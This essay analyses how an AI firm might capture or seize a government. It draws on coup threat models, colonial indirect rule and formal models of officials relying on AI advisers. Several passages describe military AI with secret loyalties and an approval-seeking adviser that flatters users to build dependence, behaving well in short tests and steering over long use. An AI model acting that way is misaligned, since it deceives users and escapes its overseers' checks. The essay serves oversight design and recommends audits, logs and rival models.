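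A captured government could also lose legitimacy without any scandal. Abiri warns that agencies put the state's authority at risk when they automate decisions in ways that weaken explanation and review. If a benefits office refused claims on the advice of an AI system that nobody could question, people might come to see the office as arbitrary, even if they never learned that a firm influenced the system. To preserve the legitimacy it borrows from the state, a firm would have to let officials give real reasons and sometimes reverse its systems' decisions, which would reduce its control.

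### When an open coup is likelier

The Forethought report argues that open coups should be taken seriously. It identifies three dangers from AI systems that surpass top human experts at tasks such as planning strategy, designing weapons and hacking. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI that openly obeys them, they could give AI systems secret loyalties, or a few people could gain access to capabilities that nobody else can match.

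The report describes four ways in which someone could use these advantages to gain military force:

- The chain of command could require military AI to obey one leader, even when his orders are illegal.
- The systems could have a secret loyalty to someone outside the chain of command.
- An attacker could hack them.
- A company or official could rapidly and secretly build a new force.

In one of its scenarios, a company automates its research, replaces its employees, raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones. He then declares himself acting head of state, without needing soldiers or an ally in the cabinet.

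A coup leader might not have to control most of the military. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggested that a coup could succeed if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to its leader and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Human soldiers in the United States are a much greater obstacle, because they are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

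An open coup is more likely when robots replace soldiers, one AI developer has a large lead, and the economy can run without most human workers. Capture is more likely while people still staff the army and the ministries, several companies offer comparable AI, and officials find the firm useful. Capture could begin with contracts and advice, long before the technology in Forethought's scenarios exists.

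The choice also depends on what happens if the firm does nothing. In the invented example, the firm loses nothing by waiting. But suppose capture is no longer possible and the government is about to break up the firm, a loss of 60. Seizure then becomes better than waiting once its chance of success exceeds 20%, because an attempt that will probably fail can still be better than a certain loss. So a firm that has quietly influenced the government for years might turn to force if it starts losing that influence.

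Unlike company executives, heads of state already hold a lawful office, so they can remove the checks on their power gradually while presenting each step as legal. Forethought includes this kind of backsliding among the dangers, and Davidson considers it less rare in established democracies than military coups. An executive at an AI firm could help such a leader in return for influence, but he would be strengthening someone who might later use the state's enlarged powers against him.

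Capture can also make a coup easier. A firm that influences military purchasing could get its own systems into the armed forces, and its leaders could decide later whether to use them to seize power. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. These measures would make an open coup harder but would do much less to stop a firm from steering a ministry's decisions.

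Other recommendations, such as auditing models for secret loyalties, sharing strategic capabilities widely, and forbidding government AI to serve partisan interests, would also hinder capture. But Forethought acknowledges that some misuse is hard to distinguish from legal activities such as lobbying. A model might refuse to plan an attack on the capital but still help with each memo, meeting and appointment that gives a firm control of a ministry.

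## How colonial powers governed through existing rulers

Colonial powers often governed through the kings and chiefs already in place. Under this system, known as indirect rule, local authorities kept their titles, but the colonial power had the final say. It is the closest large-scale precedent for a firm that rules through a state's officials.

*The British construction of indirect rule* (Ramusack, 2008) quotes the historian Michael Fisher, who defined indirect rule in India as "determinative and exclusive political control by one corporate body over a nominally sovereign state". Under his definition, both sides recognize the control, and the dominant power excludes all rivals. A prince therefore knew whom he was obeying, unlike the president in the story of Apex and Paradox, who thinks he is responding to an economic forecast.

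### Advice that rulers had to follow

In the mid-eighteenth century the East India Company, a British trading company that had acquired an army and territory in India, began placing an official called a Resident at the courts of Indian princes. In *Indirect Rule in the British Empire* (1984), Fisher writes that it became the norm in much of the Empire for a single Resident to control a state through "advice" to its ruler. British officials later copied the Indian model in Malaya and Africa because it let them expand without the costs of annexation.

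Besides advising the princes, the British restricted what they could do. From 1818, princes couldn't declare war, deal with other states or employ Europeans without British permission (Iyer 2010, *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*). Many treaties also limited the size of a prince's army, and the Company stationed its own troops in several states. Most princes owed a yearly tribute, which took up to 28% of revenue in the states Iyer studied. Otherwise, princes had considerable freedom in their internal affairs.

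Frederick Lugard, a colonial governor of Nigeria, turned the practice into a doctrine. His book *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa*, first published in 1922, became a handbook for British administrators across the region, as Ezekwem notes in a review of it. Lugard's main example was Northern Nigeria, where Muslim rulers called emirs already had judges, tax collectors and district heads. His method had five parts:

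1. Keep the emir and his officials, and give them defined duties and salaries.
2. Station a Resident beside the emir. The emir must follow the Resident's advice on general policy, but he issues the orders as his own.
3. Set the tax rate and let the emir's headmen collect the money. In the larger emirates, the emir's treasury kept half and paid his officials from it.
4. Reserve the powers that could undo the arrangement. Emirs couldn't raise armed forces, and they needed approval to impose taxes or make rules. The governor also controlled the leasing of land to outsiders.
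5. Let local custom choose the emir's successor, subject to the governor's approval, and keep the right to depose him.

Lugard pointed out that taxpayers saw the tax as their own ruler's and didn't regard the ruler's officials as British employees. He also expected the emirs to become loyal out of self-interest, since a revolt that drove out the British would bring them down too.

Lugard was defending his own system, and control was often less orderly than he made it sound. *The Residents of the British East India Company at Indian royal courts*, Wilkinson's study of the years 1798 to 1818, describes Residents who struggled with rumors, became entangled in royal family feuds and relied on Indian secretaries with interests of their own. Ramusack adds that princes usually sought political and material benefits from their agreements with the British, although the British coerced many of them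 into signing.

### Bengal from 1760 to 1772

In Bengal, the Company installed puppet rulers before it had secured the powers on Lugard's list. It defeated the Nawab, Bengal's ruler, in 1757 and replaced him with Mir Jafar. In 1760 it replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave it the revenue of three districts in return. But Mir Qasim moved his capital farther from the Company's base in Calcutta and built a new European-style army.

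Mir Qasim and the Company then quarreled over trade. The Company's employees traded privately and claimed an exemption from the internal customs duties that Indian merchants had to pay. In 1763, Mir Qasim used his formal authority as Nawab to abolish the duties for everyone, which wiped out the British traders' advantage. The Company went to war, restored Mir Jafar, and in 1764 defeated Mir Qasim's allies, the ruler of Awadh and the Mughal emperor, at Buxar.

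The victory let the Company set up a safer arrangement. In 1765, the emperor, still Bengal's nominal overlord, granted it the right to collect the province's revenue. The new Nawab, Mir Jafar's teenage son, kept his title, his court and formal responsibility for criminal justice. He gave up most of his army and lived on an allowance from the Company. Muhammad Reza Khan, a deputy acceptable to the Company, ran the Nawab's government and supervised tax collection. Robert Clive, the Company's governor, wanted the Nawab to appear to be in charge, partly so that rival European powers would have to take their complaints to him.

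The Company now had the money, but the Nawab had to keep order and took much of the blame when he failed. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed a large part of the population, perhaps millions. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that the Company had nevertheless collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768.

The Company abandoned the arrangement mainly because it couldn't tell where the money was going. Its directors in London were short of cash and suspected that Reza Khan and other intermediaries were keeping some of the revenue. In 1771 the directors ordered the Company to manage the revenue openly and through its own employees. Hastings removed Reza Khan, moved the treasury to Calcutta and halved the Nawab's allowance. The Nawabs stayed at Murshidabad, with a Resident beside them. Fisher mentions a nineteenth-century Resident, the poet Henry Torrens, whose editor wrote that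 "he had little or nothing to do".

In Bengal, Mir Qasim had enough independent power to defy the Company, so it had to fight a war to remove him. His successors were too weak to resist openly, but the officials who worked behind them could still cheat the Company.

### Egypt under Lord Cromer

Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, after a revolt led by army officers, but didn't annex it. Egypt formally remained part of the Ottoman Empire under a hereditary ruler, the khedive. Evelyn Baring, later Lord Cromer, dominated its government from 1883 to 1907, though his title was only consul general. Egyptians headed the ministries, and British advisers worked beside them. The financial adviser attended cabinet meetings, and the government could make no important financial decision without his consent. Fisher notes that at least seven of the major figures who shaped this system had significant experience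 in India.

The British government wanted Egypt to withdraw from Sudan, but the Egyptian prime minister, Sharif Pasha, refused. In January 1884, Lord Granville, the British foreign secretary, told Cromer that Egyptian ministers had to follow British advice on important questions or leave office. Sharif resigned, and his successor accepted the withdrawal.

The khedive could still cause trouble. In 1893, the young Abbas II dismissed a pro-British prime minister and appointed his own choice. Cromer objected, and they settled on a third man. Britain then strengthened its garrison. Defying the British made Abbas popular, but he didn't get the prime minister he wanted.

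When people know who is in charge, they may blame both the local ministers and the foreign official behind them, as they did in Egypt under Cromer. In 1906, British officers shooting pigeons got into a fight with villagers at Dinshawai, and a special court sentenced four villagers to hang. The case caused outrage in Egypt and Britain, and Cromer resigned the following year, citing his health. Boutros Ghali, the Egyptian minister who had presided over the court, later became prime minister. A nationalist shot him dead in 1910 and gave the trial as one of his reasons.

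### When indirect rule is chosen, and how long it lasts

*An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (Gerring et al., 2011) argues that a dominant power is more likely to rule indirectly, by delegating authority, if the weaker society already has centralized authority. A king who can tax and command his subjects gives the dominant power someone to bargain with and a government to use. Without such a ruler, the dominant power has to build an administration itself.

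Modern states are highly organized, which the theory suggests would make it easier for a dominant firm to rule through one. But the theory doesn't address whether a firm could become dominant, and an organized state has more means of resisting.

Indirect rule can be a temporary stage. *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, a study of armed groups in eastern Congo, found that the groups left more governing to village chiefs when the chiefs were powerful relative to the group. The chiefs helped the groups gain legitimacy, and over time the groups collected more taxes and administered justice themselves. The Company also moved toward direct rule in Bengal once it decided that it could manage the revenue.

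Elsewhere in India, indirect rule lasted much longer. The Company kept annexing princely states until the mutiny of 1857, when Indian soldiers in its army turned on their officers. Many princes supplied troops to help suppress it or protected Europeans in their territory, which showed the British that loyal princes were useful in a crisis. The British Crown took over from the Company in 1858 and promised to annex no more land, and the remaining princely states survived until 1947.

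### What happened to the people under indirect rule

Iyer compared Indian districts that the British had ruled directly with districts they had left to princes. A simple comparison would be misleading because the British had tended to annex better farmland, so she used the "Doctrine of Lapse", a policy of Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856. He refused to recognize adopted heirs and annexed states whose rulers died without a natural one. Whether a ruler died without a natural heir in those years was largely a matter of chance, so the policy assigned states to direct rule roughly at random.

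Eight states in Iyer's data lost a ruler this way under Dalhousie, and the British permanently annexed four of them. Of the 65 states without such a death, he annexed three. Her estimates use the 1981 and 1991 censuses, more than thirty years after independence:

| Share of villages with | Average | Estimated effect of direct rule |
|---|---|---|
| A primary school | 77% | −1 point (not statistically significant) |
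| A middle school | 25% | −9 points |
| A primary health subcenter | 8% | −5 points |
| A road | 43% | −20 points |

Directly ruled districts also had more poverty and higher infant mortality, and no significant advantage in farming. As a check, Iyer looked at rulers who died without heirs after 1858, when such deaths no longer led to annexation, and found that these deaths made no significant difference to public services overall. The main weakness is that the results depend heavily on four annexed states.

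One possible explanation is that princes had more reason to govern well. They stayed for decades, whereas in 1936 two-thirds of British district officers had held their posts for less than a year. The British could also depose a prince for misrule, and they deposed rulers in 21 of the 71 states between 1858 and 1947. Those 21 states did no better than directly ruled areas, which suggests that the advantage came from good princes rather than from indirect rule itself.

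*The Colonial Legacy in India* (Iyer and Weir, 2024) found that the gaps in schools, health centers and roads between directly and indirectly ruled areas had closed by 2001, and credits government programs that targeted poorly served areas. It also reports mixed results from other studies of indirect rule, some of which found more private investment and less land inequality in directly ruled areas. Kundu and Vats (2021), however, found 8–10% less investment in those areas.

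This evidence compares two forms of foreign rule, so it can't show how either compares with self-government. But it suggests that people could have decent roads and schools under a captured government. Good public services would therefore be poor evidence that officials were still in charge.

### Chiefs without a following

In southeastern Nigeria, most Igbo communities had no chief for the British to rule through. Elders, title societies, age groups and women's assemblies shared authority within villages. The British appointed chiefs anyway and gave each a warrant to sit on a local court. These "warrant chiefs" had powers that nobody in their communities had held before, and many used them to take bribes and force people to work.

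The British extended direct taxation to the region in 1928. In November 1929, a warrant chief in the town of Oloko began a count of people and property. A count of men had preceded the tax on men, so women there concluded that they would be taxed next. Tens of thousands of women joined protests across the region. They surrounded chiefs' houses, demanded the caps that marked their office, and attacked the local courts. Police and soldiers shot and killed about fifty women. In the 1930s, the government replaced the warrant chiefs with councils closer to the way villages had governed themselves.

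Lugard warned that a chief the people disliked would struggle to assert his authority. The warrant chiefs had little legitimacy, so ruling through them did little to make British rule acceptable. An AI firm might have the same problem if it ruled through a new oversight council created at its urging, since people have less reason to accept such a body than an old ministry or an elected legislature.

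In *Citizen and Subject* (1996), the scholar Mahmood Mamdani argued more broadly that indirect rule produced "decentralized despotism", because the colonial state let chiefs make rules, judge disputes, collect taxes and compel labor all at once. A chief who abused his people might have lost their support before colonial rule, but under it he could stay in power as long as the British backed him. In a passage on the African Review of Books website, Mamdani recounts that a government commission in Botswana confirmed widespread abuses by chiefs and headmen, and that a 1938 reform then allowed only those with official warrants to act as judges. On Mamdani's account, a colonial power changes a local institution even when it keeps it in place, because the institution's leaders start answering to that power instead of their own people.

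### How well the comparison fits an AI firm

An AI system could do parts of a Resident's job better than he did. Residents relied on secretaries and rumors for information, while a system that handled a ministry's documents could follow most of its work and advise thousands of officials at once. But a minister can ignore an AI system or ask a competitor's system for a second opinion, whereas an emir had to follow the Resident's advice on policy. The firm's influence wouldn't meet Fisher's definition of indirect rule unless the firm could exclude its rivals, perhaps through a contract covering the whole government.

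Revenue is a weaker parallel. The East India Company collected Bengal's taxes and paid the Nawab an allowance, whereas governments tax AI firms and pay them for services. Even a government that got most of its revenue from AI firms could still legally raise their taxes. A firm that ran the tax system's software might avoid the trouble the Company's directors had in tracking Bengal's money, but it still wouldn't have the right to spend the revenue.

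The colonial governor of Nigeria could reject an emir's successor or depose the emir himself. A firm can support a candidate, but it can't veto the voters' choice, and each election may bring in ministers who owe it nothing. The warrant chiefs' failure suggests that the firm would do better to win over politicians who are already popular than to promote obscure loyalists.

Bengal's peasants couldn't vote the Nawab out, so the East India Company could keep him as long as he was useful. In a democracy, voters angry about electricity prices can remove the minister an AI firm rules through, and the firm has to start again with her successor. If the successor depends on the firm just as much, the firm loses little, and the voters may feel they have dealt with the problem.

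The largest difference is that colonial powers had armies in reserve. *The Company's Sword* (2022) quotes an army captain, John Munro, who wrote in 1806 that Britain had to maintain its power in India "by the sword only". The British used troops to remove Mir Qasim, reinforced their garrison after Abbas defied them, and shot protesters in Nigeria. An AI firm that lost a similar dispute with a minister could sue, lobby or threaten to leave, but it couldn't send troops. The host state has the stronger force and legal jurisdiction over the firm, so it could arrest the firm's executives and seize its data centers.

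The comparison with colonial rule fits better in a client state, which only buys the firm's services. That state can't seize data centers in another country, and the firm's home government might pressure it if it tried to break a contract.

Military superiority also explains why colonial powers could rule indirectly without hiding it. Lugard's emirs received staffs of office that showed peasants where the emirs' power came from, and troops paraded when an emir was installed. A firm without an army would have to hide its control or make a different threat, such as to withdraw a service that the government couldn't replace.

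## How AI systems inside government could steer officials

A firm doesn't have to threaten officials who already follow its system's advice. An official in an energy ministry might rule on 100 applications a month to connect new sites to the electricity grid. The firm's AI system reads every file and makes a recommendation on 95% of them. The official has time to study 20 files herself and decides those on her own judgment. She signs the system's recommendation on 76 of the other 80, and the four without a recommendation have to wait.

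The example follows the model behind Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. If an official independently understands a share *E* of the files, and the adviser has a recommendation on a share *e*, the adviser effectively decides this share of them:

(1 − *E*) × *e*

With *E* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.95, that is 76%.

Relying on the adviser harms the official only where its interests differ from hers. The model includes the chance, which I will call *a*, that the adviser's favorite option is also the official's. If *a* is 1, she gets the result she wants on 96 files. If *a* is 0.5, she gets it on 58, still far more than the 20 she could manage alone. Even in that case, she might sensibly rely on an adviser she knows is biased, provided its 38 bad recommendations are merely useless. If each of them did as much harm as a good one did good, she would do no better with the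 adviser than alone.

In practice, *a* would vary from file to file. An AI firm has little reason to care which wind farm gets connected first, but it cares a lot about data centers. Suppose its interests conflict with the ministry's on only four of the 76 files. The official would still get the right result on 92 of the 100, and a review of the system's overall record would probably be favorable, even though the system had failed on the four files that mattered to the firm.

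She could study more files, but in the model she may have little reason to. Her gain from understanding one more file is proportional to 1 − *a* × *e*, because she would often have got a good result without checking. With *a* at 0.9, this factor falls from 0.55 to 0.145 as *e* rises from 0.5 to 0.95, so checking seems less worthwhile the better the adviser is. If she thinks *a* is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, she will check far too little.

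Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency also give subordinates more real authority. If a ministry used AI to handle three times as many files with the same staff, and to answer them faster, its officials would be both overloaded and rushed. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a subordinate whose proposal serves his own interests may want to submit it late, when his superior has little time to investigate.

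If an official asks her adviser for evidence, it may be able to prove that its proposal is worth something to her, but she still won't learn about better options it left out. When a subordinate's interests differ enough from his superior's, he does better by withholding information that would make checking easier.

### Reliance that grows with use

In that model, the official weighs whether checking is worth the effort. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, treats reliance as more like a habit. In his example, a driver starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she can't work out the route on her own.

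Oberman defines reliance as the fraction of a person's behavior that follows the advice. It changes with each round of use:

next reliance = (1 − *d*) × current reliance + *h* × (1 − current reliance)

Here *h* is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance, and *d* is how fast reliance fades. If *h* is 0.10 and *d* is 0.05, someone who starts with no reliance reaches 10% after one round, 18.5% after two and about 54% after ten. Reliance settles at two thirds, where the gain in each round equals the loss. In the earlier model, this roughly corresponds to an official who decides a third of her files independently. An adviser with recommendations on 95% of her files would then decide about 63% of all her files.

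Oberman then asks when an adviser that seeks the user's approval would cultivate reliance on purpose. In each round, the adviser can give either the most helpful answer or a flattering one that is slightly less useful but makes the user more dependent. The flattering answer earns less approval now but more later, because users who rely on the adviser second-guess it less and rate it higher.

In his numerical example, which uses different values and assumes that reliance doesn't fade, one flattering answer lowers approval by 0.10 and can raise it by 0.01 in every later round. Each round counts 5% less than the one before. In a 15-round session, flattery in the first round can raise approval in the 14 rounds that follow, for a discounted total of about 0.097, which is less than the 0.10 lost. In a 16-round session, the total is about 0.102. The adviser's best policy therefore changes from never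 cultivating reliance to cultivating it when the session lengthens from 15 rounds to 16.

The number 16 depends entirely on the values Oberman chose. The more general result is that a system could behave well in short sessions and cultivate dependence in long ones without any change in its training or goal. A ministry that tested such a system for an afternoon before using it for years could miss the problem.

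Oberman compares three safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A single check before launch | Reliance on the day of the check | Later growth in reliance, even though each message still passes the test |
| A fixed cap on reliance | How much control the user can still lose | Cultivation below the cap, or harm from past steering |
| Frequent resets of the relationship, such as wiping the adviser's memory | The incentive to cultivate reliance, if sessions are short enough | Influence within a session, or harm from past steering |

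Even a low cap on an adviser's control over behavior can permit large losses, because one bad decision may spoil everything that follows. With a horizon of about ten rounds, Oberman's formula guarantees only that an adviser controlling 5% of behavior can't destroy more than half of the total value. That is the worst case, and the actual loss may be smaller.

A ministry could limit the system's influence by requiring staff to decide some files without it. Elections may also reduce that influence somewhat, since a new minister may trust the system less than her predecessor did, but the permanent staff who brief her would still be in the habit of relying on it.

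The model leaves out several things that matter in government. It has one user and one adviser, so no colleague objects and no rival system offers a second opinion. The user either follows the advice or does what she would have done anyway, whereas a real official might use the advice to form a better plan of her own. The model also omits changes in what people want and the loss of skill when they stop doing a task. A reset could make an official wary again without restoring her ability to do the work. Oberman calls his equation a deliberate caricature and doesn't estimate *h* or *d* from data, so his result shows that growing reliance could defeat some safeguards, but not how fast reliance grows in any ministry.

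### Behavior the firm chooses openly

A firm's preferences could reach officials in four ways: through behavior it openly chooses for its models, unintended bias, a secret loyalty, or people who come with the product.

A firm could steer officials without deceiving them, by openly setting rules for what its models refuse to do. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, points out that a model's refusal removes an option from the user. Developers describe their refusal rules as a way of aligning models with human values. Lazar thinks this is partly true, but that the rules also govern the people who use the models. For example, a firm could publish a rule that its models won't take sides in antitrust cases. The rule would sound neutral, but a competition authority that relied on the models would lose their help with a case against the firm.

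Lazar also notes that a tiny influence on each person can add up to a large effect. In an evenly divided electorate, moving each voter by a fraction of a percent could decide an election. Tiny influences on thousands of officials who use one system may add up in the same way, although most of their decisions aren't close votes.

How far an AI system's advice can move people depends partly on how persuasive the system is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human without being told which, and then rated the proposal again.

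Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI moved opinions by about 13 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues and been paid to research them for about eight hours. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised them by about 7 pence.

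AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of information it provides. AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much opinions moved. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants largely couldn't tell them apart. This suggests a ministry could reduce AI's advantage by insisting on short briefs, although a short brief from an AI system might still be as persuasive as one from a champion debater.

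The shift from AI conversations also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 points after five to ten months. That is reassuring about a single conversation, but an official might consult a system every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect.

They also warn that persuasive AI could give power to the firms that supply it, even if every user had equal access, because suppliers can decide which positions their models will argue for. Their participants, however, were taking paid online surveys, while an official deciding a real case has legal duties, colleagues who may disagree, and often years of experience with the subject. The experiments show that AI can persuade survey participants about public policy, but they are weaker evidence that it could get a particular official to approve a particular merger.

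### Bias that nobody intended

A model might favor its maker even if no one planned it, for instance because of its training data. Tests for this bias have had mixed results.

*Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether models change a forecast when their maker's name appears. The models read a tweet, with or without a company's tag, and estimated the probability that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Each model gave 3,000 responses with no tag, 3,000 with its own maker's tag and 15,000 with other companies' tags. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2% higher when the tweet carried the tag of its maker, Anthropic. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 showed no such effect for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9% lower with Google's tag.

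*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) examined how models respond to news stories about their makers and about other companies. It rated partiality from −1 to 1, where 1 means a model always responds favorably to its maker and unfavorably to the others. Models from xAI scored 0.15.

These effects are modest and don't all point the same way. A lean of 3% would rarely change a clear decision, though it could tip close ones. Both tests compare how a model treats its own maker with how it treats other companies, so a model that favored every company in the test equally would score zero. The tests are therefore little help in detecting bias toward the AI industry as a whole, which matters more for decisions on AI taxes or limits on data centers.

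A third set of experiments suggests that some favoritism depends on the identity a model is given. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models associated positive words more strongly with the company linked to their assigned identity than with its competitors. When researchers told them they were a fictional model called Kingo, they favored Ramp AI, the fictional company that had supposedly trained it. A ministry might therefore change a system's leanings just by giving it another name. Word associations may not predict policy recommendations, however, so the ministry would need to test this on its own work.

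Bias in a drafting tool could also change what its users think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), participants wrote about social media with suggestions from a model that either supported or criticized it. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the supportive model said social media was good for society. Among people who hadn't used an opinionated model, opinion was balanced, and 33% said social media was not good for society. These percentages count opposite answers, so the difference between them doesn't measure the size of the effect.

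The model added to participants' own arguments rather than replacing them. An official might draft a memo in a similar way, so this experiment is more relevant to ministries than one in which a chatbot openly argues a case. But the participants weren't officials defending a draft to their superiors. The researchers had also deliberately given the models opinions, so the results show what a slanted assistant can do but don't measure how slanted ordinary assistants are.

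### Secret loyalties and people who come with the product

The experiments above don't directly test for a secret loyalty like the one in Kastner's scenario. They might detect a crude loyalty as favoritism toward the AI's maker, but they could miss one that affected only a few important decisions.

Oberman's model also suggests that a message can build a user's reliance on the system while recommending exactly what the user would have done anyway. An auditor who checked each message for bad advice would therefore find none in the months when the system was gaining an official's trust. But an honest, useful system would leave the same record, so growing trust isn't evidence of a hidden loyalty.

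The last way to steer officials is through the vendor's engineers and outside consultants, who might decide which documents the system can search, what its summaries include and which cases it sends to a human. These choices affect how much officials understand for themselves. An official who suspects a problem may have to ask the vendor's engineer whether the system is working properly, and she may be reluctant to press him if she hopes to work for the vendor one day.

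The persuasion experiments don't measure this kind of influence, because their persuaders were strangers to the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. An engineer who has helped a department for two years might persuade officials who would ignore a chatbot. But relying on people raises the firm's risk of exposure.

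### Where governments already use AI

Governments used automated systems long before chatbots. Lazar lists criminal justice, tax audits, public health, social services, immigration and defense among the areas that rely on them. Some of these systems inform decisions about parole or visas and can seriously affect people's lives. But a tool that produces a risk score has less room to steer an official than a system that drafts her options and answers her questions.

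Some of the most sensitive parts of the American government have since begun using more general systems. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, Anthropic's Claude reportedly played a part in the American raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and helped with targeting in the conflict with Iran. An executive order gives at least some agencies access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

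Outside review of such uses is weak. Forethought points out that contracts often forbid companies to retain data, that legislatures often lack access and expertise, and that much of the work is secret. No specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military. A separate executive order requires government AI to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, but Forethought's author considers current methods of measuring these qualities insufficient. An agency can therefore demand neutrality in a contract without being able to verify it.

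A ban on retaining data makes it harder for a firm to follow an agency's work and adjust the model's advice to each case, but it doesn't stop a bias that is already in the model. The ban also prevents the firm from spotting a pattern of bad advice, so the agency has to do so itself.

Forethought worries mainly about the government abusing AI, not about a firm steering the government. Human officials can refuse or delay unlawful orders, as some South Korean commanders did during the 2024 martial law crisis, but AI systems might carry them out. If the government decides what its systems will do and can enforce that decision, the state is using the firm's technology to extend its own power. The firm has influence only if officials can't see or change how the systems behave.

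### Rival models, logs and expert staff

Governments can keep *E* high, or at least make better use of the checking they can do. One way is to get a second opinion from a competitor's model. If the two systems disagreed on 15 of the 76 files, the energy official could spend most of her limited time on those 15. The comparison could also expose advice that served only one firm. *Value Leakage* offers some support for this approach, because it found that the models didn't all favor their own makers.

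Checking one AI system's advice against a competitor's would be less useful for catching bias that benefits all AI firms. Two competing systems might both exaggerate the economic harm of an AI tax, and their agreement would make the forecast look more reliable. The official also needs access to a second system, which may be difficult to get if changing suppliers is expensive.

Logging preserves evidence that a busy official can't examine at the time. Forethought proposes keeping comprehensive records of government AI use, automatically reporting suspicious behavior to oversight bodies, and strengthening the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and create records that other AI systems can search. Logs also let auditors study months of advice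 together, which could reveal a bias that no single message shows. But the auditors need independent tools, because a system from the same firm might share the bias it is supposed to find.

Expert staff raise *E* directly. If the energy ministry hired enough engineers to study half of its files, the AI system's share of the decisions would fall from 76% to 47.5%. Knowledge also seems to offer some protection against persuasion, though perhaps not much. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

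The ministry would also have to keep paying those engineers. As the system improved, they would find fewer mistakes, and a finance minister looking for savings might reasonably ask why she needed them. Sharing responsibility among more reviewers may not help. Aghion and Tirole show that when several superiors share the benefit of a good decision, each may leave more of the checking to the others.

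Expert review will probably work best in fields where the state already employs specialists who do the work themselves, such as engineers at a grid operator. It will be harder in AI policy, where many of the people qualified to check a firm's advice work for that firm or its competitors.

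## Power from supplying services that others cannot replace

An official who distrusts an AI system's advice may still be unable to stop using the system. If her agency has no other way to process its claims or search its files, the supplier has power over her even when she checks every recommendation.

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson argued that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence increases with how much B wants what A supplies, and decreases with how easily B can get it elsewhere. For example, villagers with only one well depend heavily on its owner, but they depend on the owner much less once someone else digs a second well, even though they need as much water as before.

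Emerson also described how the weaker party can improve its position. A ministry could learn to do without some of the service, find a second supplier, or bargain jointly with other ministries. It could also become a customer the firm needs to keep.

### What it costs to leave

Suppose a benefits agency pays an AI firm $30 million a year (an invented figure) to process claims, and a competitor offers the same service at the same price. The agency would still face one-time costs if it switched.

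| Cost of switching | Amount |
|---|---|
| Retraining 5,000 staff for two days, at $400 a day each | $4 million |
| Transferring data and rebuilding connected software | $10 million |
| Paying for the second system during a six-month changeover | $15 million |
| Late and mistaken payments during the changeover | $11 million |
| Total | $40 million |

Spread over a five-year contract, that is $8 million a year. The firm can therefore raise its annual price by about 27%, from $30 million to almost $38 million, before the agency would save money by leaving.

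The firm could instead ask the agency to change a policy, such as by dropping a plan for outside auditors to test the system. The agency would agree if it valued the audits at $25 million over the five years, because leaving would cost it $40 million, but it would leave if it valued them at $60 million.

Price increases and policy concessions both draw on the same $40 million. A firm that has already added $6 million a year to its price can extract only $10 million more in concessions, so a firm that cares mainly about policy should keep its price low. A low price therefore doesn't show that the supplier lacks leverage. Späth and Molinero Junior report that cloud companies have offered the US government discounts of up to 75%, and that some AI companies have offered agencies their models for free. Companies also give discounts simply to win customers, so we can't tell from these offers what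 they plan to do later.

The example assumes that the agency can tolerate six months of disruption. An army in combat might not survive even a few days of it, so it would tolerate far more from its supplier before leaving. But an agency that keeps its data in a portable format and already uses a second system for some claims could leave for much less than $40 million.

### Does outsourcing feed on itself?

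Späth and Molinero Junior argue that this kind of dependence reinforces itself. Agencies that outsource work to technology companies come to depend on them, which gives the companies political leverage that they use to win more outsourcing. The evidence for each step is weaker than for the one before.

Outsourcing can create dependence. NASA retired the Space Shuttle in 2011 and now relies mainly on SpaceX to take astronauts and supplies to the International Space Station. In cloud computing, the Government Accountability Office found that restrictive licenses had raised costs and reduced choice at six federal agencies. Späth and Molinero Junior expect AI to be harder to replace than cloud storage, because agencies will adopt a model's way of sorting information and struggle to imagine another. That is plausible, but they offer less evidence for it than for the ordinary costs of switching.

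It is less clear how much leverage dependence provides. In June 2025, Trump and Musk quarreled over Trump's budget bill. Trump threatened to cut government funding for Musk's companies, and Musk threatened to decommission the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts. Musk withdrew his threat within hours, and Trump signed the bill a month later. The Wall Street Journal then reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were too important to cancel. The government's dependence on SpaceX seems to have protected the company from punishment without giving Musk control over the budget.

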